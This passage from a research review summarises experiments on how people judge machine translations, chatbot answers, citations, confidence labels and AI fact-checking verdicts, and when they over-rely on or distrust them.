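Mehandru and colleagues ran an experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions from Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They then judged the same sentences again, with 35 physicians seeing a back-translation and the other 30 seeing a label from quality-estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is. The best label stated that the translation's meaning was consistent with the source.

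The labels raised the physicians' CWA from 0.112 to 0.196, while back-translation barely changed it, from 0.079 to 0.086. But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For a sentence telling the patient to take two antibiotics, 94% of physicians who saw the back-translation correctly withheld the Chinese version, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For the sentence "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. The software had given its best label to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians considered moderately harmful or worse.

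The averages did not show this because the labels helped physicians more with adequate translations, while back-translations helped more with inadequate ones. About half of the sentences were adequate, so gains on one kind could cancel losses on the other. CWA also gives an unnecessary call to an interpreter the same weight as a dangerous instruction, which few hospitals would do. The physicians were more confident using the labels (2.6 out of 5) than using Google Translate with back-translation (1.6), even though they missed more of the dangerous errors with the labels.

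### Errors that back-translation hides or adds

A back-translation is itself a translation, so it can mislead the sender in two ways. It can hide an error by restoring the original meaning. If a system translates the idiom "tit for tat" word for word, the result may be nonsense to the recipient, but translating it back word for word produces perfect English. A back-translation can also add an error to a translation that was right, and the sender cannot tell which step went wrong.

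How often a suspicious back-translation means a real error depends on how many translations are wrong. Suppose back-translation hides a fifth of the wrong translations and makes a tenth of the right ones look wrong. If 50 of 100 translations are wrong, 40 of them will look wrong, along with five good ones, so 89% of the suspicious back-translations will point to real errors. If only ten are wrong, eight of them will look wrong, along with nine good ones, and the figure falls to 47%. About half of the translations were bad in the experiments by Ki and colleagues and by Mehandru and colleagues, so a sender using a better translation system should expect a larger share of false alarms.

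The rate of hidden errors also depends on the back-translator. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals translated into 24 languages. One error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300, and others turned "must" into "should". A small language model then translated the text back into English, and a program checked whether each error was still visible. Oksanen tested the model before and after training it on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

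After training, the model's back-translations of unaltered text matched the English manuals more closely, with scores rising from 80.0 to 84.9 on one standard measure and from 50.9 to 70.7 on another. But the share of planted errors that remained visible fell from 87% to 67%, excluding cases in which a whole condition was missing. For weakened obligations, such as "should" in place of "must", it fell from 94% to 30%. The model had apparently learned the manufacturer's stock phrases and wrote them even when they didn't match the translation. The share of its back-translations of unaltered text that copied the English manual word for word rose from 1.3% to 21.1%.

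A company that chose its back-translator by these scores would therefore have chosen the one that hid more errors, and its English-speaking reviewers would have had more reason to feel reassured. Oksanen simulated the reviewer with rules, so the experiment shows which errors a person could have seen, but not how many a person would have caught. The model was very small by current standards, and larger ones might memorize stock phrases less readily.

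The question tables that Ki and colleagues tested can't solve this problem, because the second set of answers comes from the back-translation. If the back-translation has changed "should" back to "must", the answers will match despite the mistranslation.

Oksanen also trained the same model to read the English and the translation together and report any difference. Its detection rate rose from 22% to 90%, again excluding missing conditions, though it caught only 62% of changed units. On real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false. A sender can confirm a report of a changed number by finding the number in the Finnish text, but has to trust a report of a weakened obligation. Oksanen had a similar problem, checking the planted Finnish errors by hand but relying on Claude Opus 5.5 to check a sample in 16 other languages.

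In *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 clinicians about their work with patients who spoke another language. When they worked through human interpreters, the clinicians often checked the translation by asking patients to repeat the treatment plan in their own words. They also watched patients' faces, and compared how long the interpreter spoke to the patient with how long the interpreter spent reporting back. Deng and colleagues cite a case in which Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine, meaning to stop taking it for now, into a Chinese instruction to keep taking it. Asking the patient to repeat the plan would probably have exposed the mistake, unless the translation of the answer hid it.

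## Chatbot answers judged by their length, citations and stated doubt

Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the answer, whereas a doctor with a back-translation has a second text to compare with the first. The answer may come with an explanation, links or a phrase such as "I'm not sure", but these come from the same system that may have got the answer wrong. Readers still use them as cues, much as people in the trivia experiments used fluency.

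### How accurate people think the answers are

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 122 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation. Two groups saw multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

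The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for both exam models and 0.78 for the trivia model. Estimates by people who read the models' explanations had an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, so very little of the models' information about their own errors reached these readers.

Readers of the exam answers were also too confident on average. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence would range evenly from low to high. The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, so a reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. That expectation can't explain the low AUC, though, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

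### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and short ones had a median of 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

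People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of length. But the extra reasons evidently did not help non-experts spot errors.

Expressions of doubt strongly affected people's ratings, as expected. They gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began with "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence. To see what would happen if the two matched, they kept only the ratings of answers whose phrase happened to fit that confidence, such as a doubtful phrase with low confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling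 right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations.

This is a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also improved people's estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. For the exam questions, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% if they had kept its answer. Learning that option A is probably wrong doesn't tell a reader which of the other three is right. Matched wording would help where a doubtful reader can ask someone else or look the answer up.

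Instructing a model to sound doubtful can also introduce errors into its explanation. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to say it was not sure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

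### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbot answers often come with both an explanation and links. To separate their effects, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Some answers stood alone, while others came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants could open the sources but not search the web.

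The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. As a result, the wrong answers tended to be more plausible than the right ones. When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' overall accuracy | Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
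|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources undid much of the sources' protection against error, because people accepted more wrong answers than they did with sources alone.

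People were most confident when they had both an explanation and sources, but they were slightly more accurate with sources alone. When Theta was wrong, sources still raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43, even though more than two-thirds still accepted the wrong answer.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could catch the error without looking anything up. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them in Brazil. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

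This comparison is weaker than the others because Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found the contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers instead of planting them, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. A contradiction is good evidence of an error, but a reader has to notice it, and a more capable model would probably contradict itself less often when it is wrong.

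### Citations that readers do not open

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether a citation raises trust even when it has nothing to do with the answer. They invited 303 people to ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and the rest got random links left over from other participants' questions.

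Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. One citation raised trust as much as five.

Each citation appeared only as a number, and readers had to move the cursor over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. In the rest, random citations looked the same as relevant ones, so the lower trust in random citations must come from the few answers for which readers saw an address, or from chance differences between the groups. When readers looked at the addresses of random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference).

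The statistical evidence from comparing zero, one and five citations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person had supplied ten of them. They also did not assess whether the answers were right. Higher trust in a correct answer isn't a mistake, even if a worthless citation caused it. People who looked at the addresses trusted the answers less, but looking may not have lowered their trust, since people who already had doubts would be more likely to look.

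Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that sources helped people, which seems to conflict with these results, but their sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and some participants read them. Participants opened at least one source on 318 of the 1,232 occasions when they could (26%), although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any and 19.5% for those who had none.

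If every group would have scored 19.5% without sources, a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers came from the quarter of occasions when people opened a source. This estimate is rough because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have clicked more. Still, it suggests that both experiments are right. An unopened citation raises trust in the answer whatever its quality, but opening it can expose an error. A system that cited irrelevant pages would still raise trust, but its users would lose most of the help in finding errors.

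Even among people who opened a source when Theta was wrong, 63% still gave the wrong answer. Explanations may discourage people from opening sources, since those shown an explanation did so slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Confidence scores that match the answer and scores that do not

Some systems state their confidence as a label or percentage. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when such labels are misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles.

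For eight puzzles the confidence label matched the advice, high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. For seven it was reversed, and for the other five it was "medium". The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only two when it was reversed.

Reversed labels caused both over-reliance and under-reliance. Among people whose first answer was right, the ratio of those who abandoned it after wrong advice to those who kept it rose from 0.14 to 0.46 when the AI sounded sure. The effect on under-reliance was larger. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the ratio of those who rejected right advice to those who took it rose from 0.53 with high confidence to 5.96 with low confidence.

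The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", were more accurate than calibration requires. A calibrated system that states 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, but these high-confidence labels never accompanied a wrong answer. The 20-point gain therefore shows what labels that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones could achieve, and a real system's labels would help less.

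Across the experiment, the high and low labels matched the advice only eight times out of 15, little better than chance, but people still followed them. They also rated the advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

Real systems' stated confidence can be just as uninformative. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On some questions, the players answered first, then saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI began with sound reasoning but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The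 other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players had also said nitrogen and kept their answer, but a team that followed the higher score would have got it wrong.

When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between them worked about as well as chance. This was a hard test, because the questions were written to be difficult for both people and AI, and the 16 systems came from different builders, so 93% from one may not mean the same as 93% from another. Still, the result contrasts with what Steyvers and colleagues found when they measured internal confidence. A system's stated confidence can convey little of the information it holds about its likely errors.

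These experts seldom gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong suggestion (1.7% of cases), and they failed to adopt a right suggestion in 3.9% of cases. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team passed up the right answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. Players also trusted explanations that included quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right.

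### Advice that makes people more confident in themselves

A chatbot's answer can change how confident people are in their own judgment as well as in the chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

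In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it for a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

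People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, or about 51% on average. Overall confidence was 77.0 out of 100 for people with the chatbot and 65.3 for people who worked alone. So the chatbot raised confidence by nearly 12 points and accuracy by five to six. If we read the confidence scale as a percentage of puzzles solved, people who worked alone were overconfident by about 20 points and people with the chatbot by about 26.

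Confidence did not fall detectably in people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested this more directly by asking them how confident they were after each puzzle. Confidence averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 on one puzzle without it. It was no lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong, even though accuracy fell from 74.4% to 37.7%. Within each kind of puzzle, more confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. Their confidence therefore partly reflected how well they understood the problem, but not whether the chatbot had misled them.

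The researchers chose puzzles designed to mislead and made the chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, so these rates do not estimate how often people make mistakes when using a chatbot in everyday life. Shaw says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the experiments are a clean demonstration, not a full map of how people use AI.

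The effect also appears in tasks without a single right answer. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers gave AI-written plans to a randomly chosen group, which raised that group's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. Each AI plan had one key step removed, with nothing to mark the gap. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the AI's plan thoroughly enough and left out key information.

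Asking the chatbot more questions can have a similar effect. Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then asked them to answer the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the first answer. Of 47 answers, only three changed, all from wrong to right. Participants' confidence rose for 19 answers and fell for eight. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer, but this is weak evidence because the model may be repeating a mistake.

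*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a study from a German university, is relevant to this question but cannot settle it. The researchers surveyed students and staff three times over six months and gave them four mathematical problems. On the hardest, finding the best solution under several constraints, 47.8% answered correctly. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 32.2 or 34.6 percentage points, depending on the measure, so it was roughly 80%. Fewer people, by about 14 points, thought they could prove the answer was correct, so they had some sense that believing an answer differs from being able to verify it.

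The last survey had only 23 participants and no group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues asked people how confident they were only if they had used ChatGPT for the problem, but the accuracy figure appears to include everyone. The accuracy of the people who were 80% confident may therefore have been higher than 47.8%, and the study provides no evidence that ChatGPT caused the gap.

### What people know about the system

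Readers also judge an answer by what they know about the system that produced it. In most of these experiments, about half the answers were wrong, which participants did not know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the more realistic case in which people know a system is usually right but sometimes wrong.

In one study, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, all fields outside their expertise. They read GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the list gave no overall advantage.

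Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who expect an answer to be right tend to notice what supports it. Their experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because it had no comparison group that believed the system was unreliable. Online articles that contained the same mistakes as GPT-4's answers could also have raised confidence in wrong answers.

Expecting a system to be right is often sensible. In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who discussed the questions with it before choosing an answer got 69%. They would have scored higher by accepting all its answers, but they would have caught none of its errors.

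The models in these experiments date mostly from 2022 to 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would get far more of the same questions right. If readers' confidence stayed the same, they would on average overestimate the models' accuracy by less, and might underestimate it, without getting any better at recognizing a wrong answer.

With an explanation and no sources, people accepted 82.8% of Theta's wrong answers. At that rate, they would accept about 41 errors if half of 100 answers were wrong, and about four if only five were wrong. Relying on the explanation would cause far less harm in total when errors were rare, but it would protect people no better against any particular error. Sources would also be a poor basis for rejecting answers. At the rates in the experiment, people with sources would reject about 25 of the 95 right answers and catch fewer than two of the five wrong ones.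 They would probably accept more right answers to ordinary questions, since the experiment used facts that most people find surprising.

Rare errors also make it harder to learn when to distrust a system. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. But each participant had the chatbot available for six puzzles, and it was wrong about half the time, so most soon saw it fail. If it had been wrong only 5% of the time, about three in four participants would have seen no wrong answers.

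## Claims checked with an AI explanation or with retrieved passages

Unlike a chatbot user, who judges an answer by whatever the chatbot supplies with it, a fact-checker starts with a claim from elsewhere and can choose a tool to check it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) compares two such tools, a search system that finds relevant passages and a language model that gives a verdict with reasons.

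In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some workers saw only the claims. Others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that software had selected, averaging 188 words each. A third group saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had generated from the same ten paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true.

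Workers judged claims correctly 59% of the time without help, 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But GPT-3.5's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and these averages don't show how workers did on the other 22%.

| Help | Accuracy on claims GPT-3.5 got right | Accuracy on claims GPT-3.5 got wrong |
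|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Reasons for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5 were less accurate than people with no help, which is over-reliance. The claims GPT-3.5 got wrong were harder for everyone, but people given retrieved passages were still at least as accurate on them as people with no help.

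Which tool gives the higher average depends on $q$, the share of claims the model gets right. If the accuracies in the table held for other values of $q$, explanations would beat passages when

$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.79q + 0.54(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above about 0.70. GPT-3.5 was only slightly better than that, hence the near tie. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would average 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Models have improved so much since 2023 that explanations probably now win on average. At the rates in the table, though, people would still accept about two-thirds of the wrong verdicts.

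Passages did not help people recognize when their judgments might be wrong. Si and colleagues converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and people who had help averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong. Those with passages were more confident than those with explanations alone, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

### Reasons for both sides, and both tools at once

To reduce over-reliance, Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one paragraph on why each claim was true and another on why it was false, and showed people both. People's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on claims where the ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong and fell by 14 points where it was right. Because the ordinary explanation was right for 78% of claims, the loss lowered overall accuracy by about 11 points, while the gain raised it by only about 5. At these rates, showing both sides would improve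 overall accuracy only if the model were wrong on more than 40% of claims.

Both changes happened because people had no single verdict to follow and had to choose between two arguments. Their most common method, in 41.8% of comments, was to pick the more convincing one. That works if the false side is hard to argue. The argument against the Neptune claim relied on counting proposed missions as visits and treating 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13", so a careful reader could reject it without a source. In another 26.9% of comments, people said that both paragraphs reached the same conclusion, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue its assigned side. That failure was a useful clue, but a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

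False claims were sometimes easy to argue for. One ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third of all time, with 2,326 wins. The paragraph supporting the claim repeated that he was third, and the paragraph against it put him fifth. Someone with the right Wikipedia passage could look up the ranking, but someone with only the two paragraphs couldn't tell which was right. Two-sided reasons reduced over-reliance because they removed the verdict, but since they added no evidence, they didn't beat search.

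Another group got the ten passages together with the ordinary one-sided explanation, which now cited them. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and Si and colleagues found no significant benefit over passages alone. GPT-3.5 had written the explanation from the same passages, so the explanation gave readers no new facts. Gaps in the passages also made both tools less useful. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 80.4% when the passages contained everything needed to settle a claim and 67.6% when they did not.

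However, with only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. At GPT-3.5's accuracy, the figures in the table imply that people with both tools would be right about 77% of the time, slightly more than with either tool alone. The paper also overstates the combination's benefit when it says in the introduction that using both tools significantly reduces over-reliance, because its own test of the rise from 35% to 43% was not significant (p = 0.15).

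### Why a wrong explanation persuades

The workers' comments suggest that they accepted wrong explanations because they knew nothing about the subject and the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages. A model can quote a passage accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reader who sees only the quotation can't tell what the model left out. GPT-3.5 could also often write a plausible case for either verdict, and a plausible case is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that such a case is harder to write when the verdict is wrong.

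People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, GPT-3.5 called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. People who rejected a correct explanation had usually trusted their own knowledge or guessed. One worker accepted a false claim because they thought they remembered hearing on a tour of Alcatraz that the prison had a music room for well-behaved inmates.

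Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that people skip checking because it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. They tested this with mazes, where an AI suggested which exit the path led to. Explanations that made the suggestion quick to verify reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, because people could already check the suggestion with little effort. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance.

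The two accounts are compatible because explanations differ in what they let the reader check. If an explanation highlights a route through a maze, the reader can trace the route and see whether it hits a wall. An explanation that asserts that Torre ranks third saves the reader the time of reading ten paragraphs but doesn't help them check the ranking. Even with citations, checking was still slow in the group that had both tools, because each citation pointed to a paragraph of almost 200 words.

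### Evidence placed beside the verdict

People may be more likely to read evidence when it takes less effort to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened on the same screen with a click. Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' study, where the sources were links to outside pages, participants opened a source on only 26% of occasions. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but Warren and colleagues had also told people that their job was to decide whether to rely on the AI.

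One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on people's confidence or on how often they used the AI's verdict. Overall, they used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. People could use the verdict or ask for more research, so anyone in doubt could avoid answering. Si and colleagues' participants faced a different choice, so their rates, which look much worse, are not directly comparable.

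Explanations partly replaced the evidence. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped, unlike Google DeepMind's comparison of nine versions of a fact-checking assistant. The pilot sessions offer a hint, because testers who were simply asked whether each claim was true, with no time limit, often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

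Evidence can also contain misleading cues. Because the researchers had removed the publishers' names from the documents, some participants trusted documents that included statistics, even though made-up statistics can look the same as real ones.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 people checked an article about the film industry against its dataset, choosing among two AI tools, a table and a chart builder. Nine asked the AI first and then checked its conclusion by hand, which was the most common approach. Six started by hand and used the AI afterwards. Participants opened the chart builder 55 times after an automatic AI check, often to audit it. One participant was "mostly sure" of an answer once both AI tools agreed on it, and completely sure if a chart agreed too. The chart deserves more weight than this participant gave it, because two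 AI tools can easily make the same error, while a chart comes straight from the data. The study was exploratory, and its participants were mostly experienced with both charts and AI, so it is weak evidence of what other readers would do.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before the AI can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation from the start, but did not eliminate it. The designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking.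 The main comparison pools the three designs, so it supports making people pause in general more strongly than it supports making them decide first.

People who choose an answer before seeing the AI's will at least notice when the two differ. But choosing first doesn't give them knowledge they lack, and it may make them more reluctant to give up a wrong answer.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), all 233 participants first judged ten claims using documents from Wikipedia, and then saw an AI's verdict on each. The AI was right about seven of the claims. On the other three, participants ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time, even though they had decided first. We can't tell how much deciding first helped, because the study had no group that saw the AI's verdict immediately.

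In their experiment, He and colleagues varied how people reached their first decision. One group judged each claim as a whole, and another checked it in three parts and then combined the results. For a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the second group checked whether it is a treaty, whether its purpose was to extend the world trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization is a party to it. This group later saw the AI's answer to each part as well as its verdict on the whole claim.

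Checking in parts made people less accurate overall, at 66% compared with 71%. When the AI was wrong, both groups averaged 34%. When it was right, accuracy fell from about 86% to 80%, so the extra steps mainly made people reject good advice. Another group also had to rate how useful each document was. They scored 62% and experienced more mental strain. According to the paper's abstract, the step-by-step method can do better when advice is misleading. That was true of two of the three claims with wrong advice, but on the third, accuracy fell from 33% to 15%.

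One true claim, about a Wampanoag chief's naval service, suggests how checking a claim in parts can lower accuracy. The documents did not contain enough to verify one of the claim's three parts. Accuracy was 80% among people who judged the claim as a whole and 50% among those who checked the parts separately. Separate checking made the missing evidence more noticeable, and people may have treated "not verified" as "false". Accuracy barely changed for another claim with a part that the documents did not contain enough to settle. That claim was false, so the same mistake would still have led to the right verdict.

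Among people who checked in parts, the half who judged the parts more accurately got 70% of the final answers right, compared with 58% for the other half. The difference may only mean that careful or knowledgeable people do better at both.

### Crowdworkers and journalists

People who can already check claims well have less to gain from help. In Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judged eight news stories, first alone and then with a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI that was right about six of them. The crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's 75%. The journalists' accuracy was 88% alone and 89% with the AI.

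Some participants saw only the rating, while others also saw highlighted passages or a written explanation. With written explanations, the crowdworkers were no longer significantly less accurate than the journalists. That comparison included only ten journalists. People wrote the explanations, so the result shows what a very good explanation might achieve.

Explanations also increased the crowdworkers' trust in the AI. Both groups still followed the two wrong ratings less than the right ones, and the journalists followed the wrong ones less than the crowdworkers did, although according to the paper's abstract the added trust can lead crowdworkers to "blindly trust" wrong predictions. The test was easy because the researchers had deliberately attached the wrong ratings to stories that were clearly true or clearly false, whereas Si and colleagues deliberately used hard claims.

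### Letting the AI decide some claims alone

All these experiments left the final decision to a person. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked which claims a person should decide. In their first experiment, 1,501 Americans judged 30 statements each. Every statement came with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, without reasons. The researchers had calibrated these estimates and told participants so.

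Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing $x$. A program that simply follows the AI is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. A person should therefore decide only when

$$V(x) > \max(x,\,1-x)$$

When the AI gives a probability of 57%, following it is right 57% of the time, but people are right about 64% of the time. At 81%, people are right only about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. The cutoffs between relying on people and relying on the AI were 33% and 69%.

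A second experiment, with 2,000 people, tested this division.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points, because a probability near 50% gives them very little information.

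People did worse than the AI on statements where the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that people called certainly false were true, and 16% of those they called certainly true were false, even though they learned the right answer after each judgment. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, but this did little harm to accuracy.

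This seems to contradict the finding that people over-rely on AI. One possible reason for the difference is that an explanation persuades people more than a number alone, but the two experiments also used different claims and payments. In both experiments, people would have done better on average by always following the AI. Those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations scored 74%, while its verdicts were 78% accurate.

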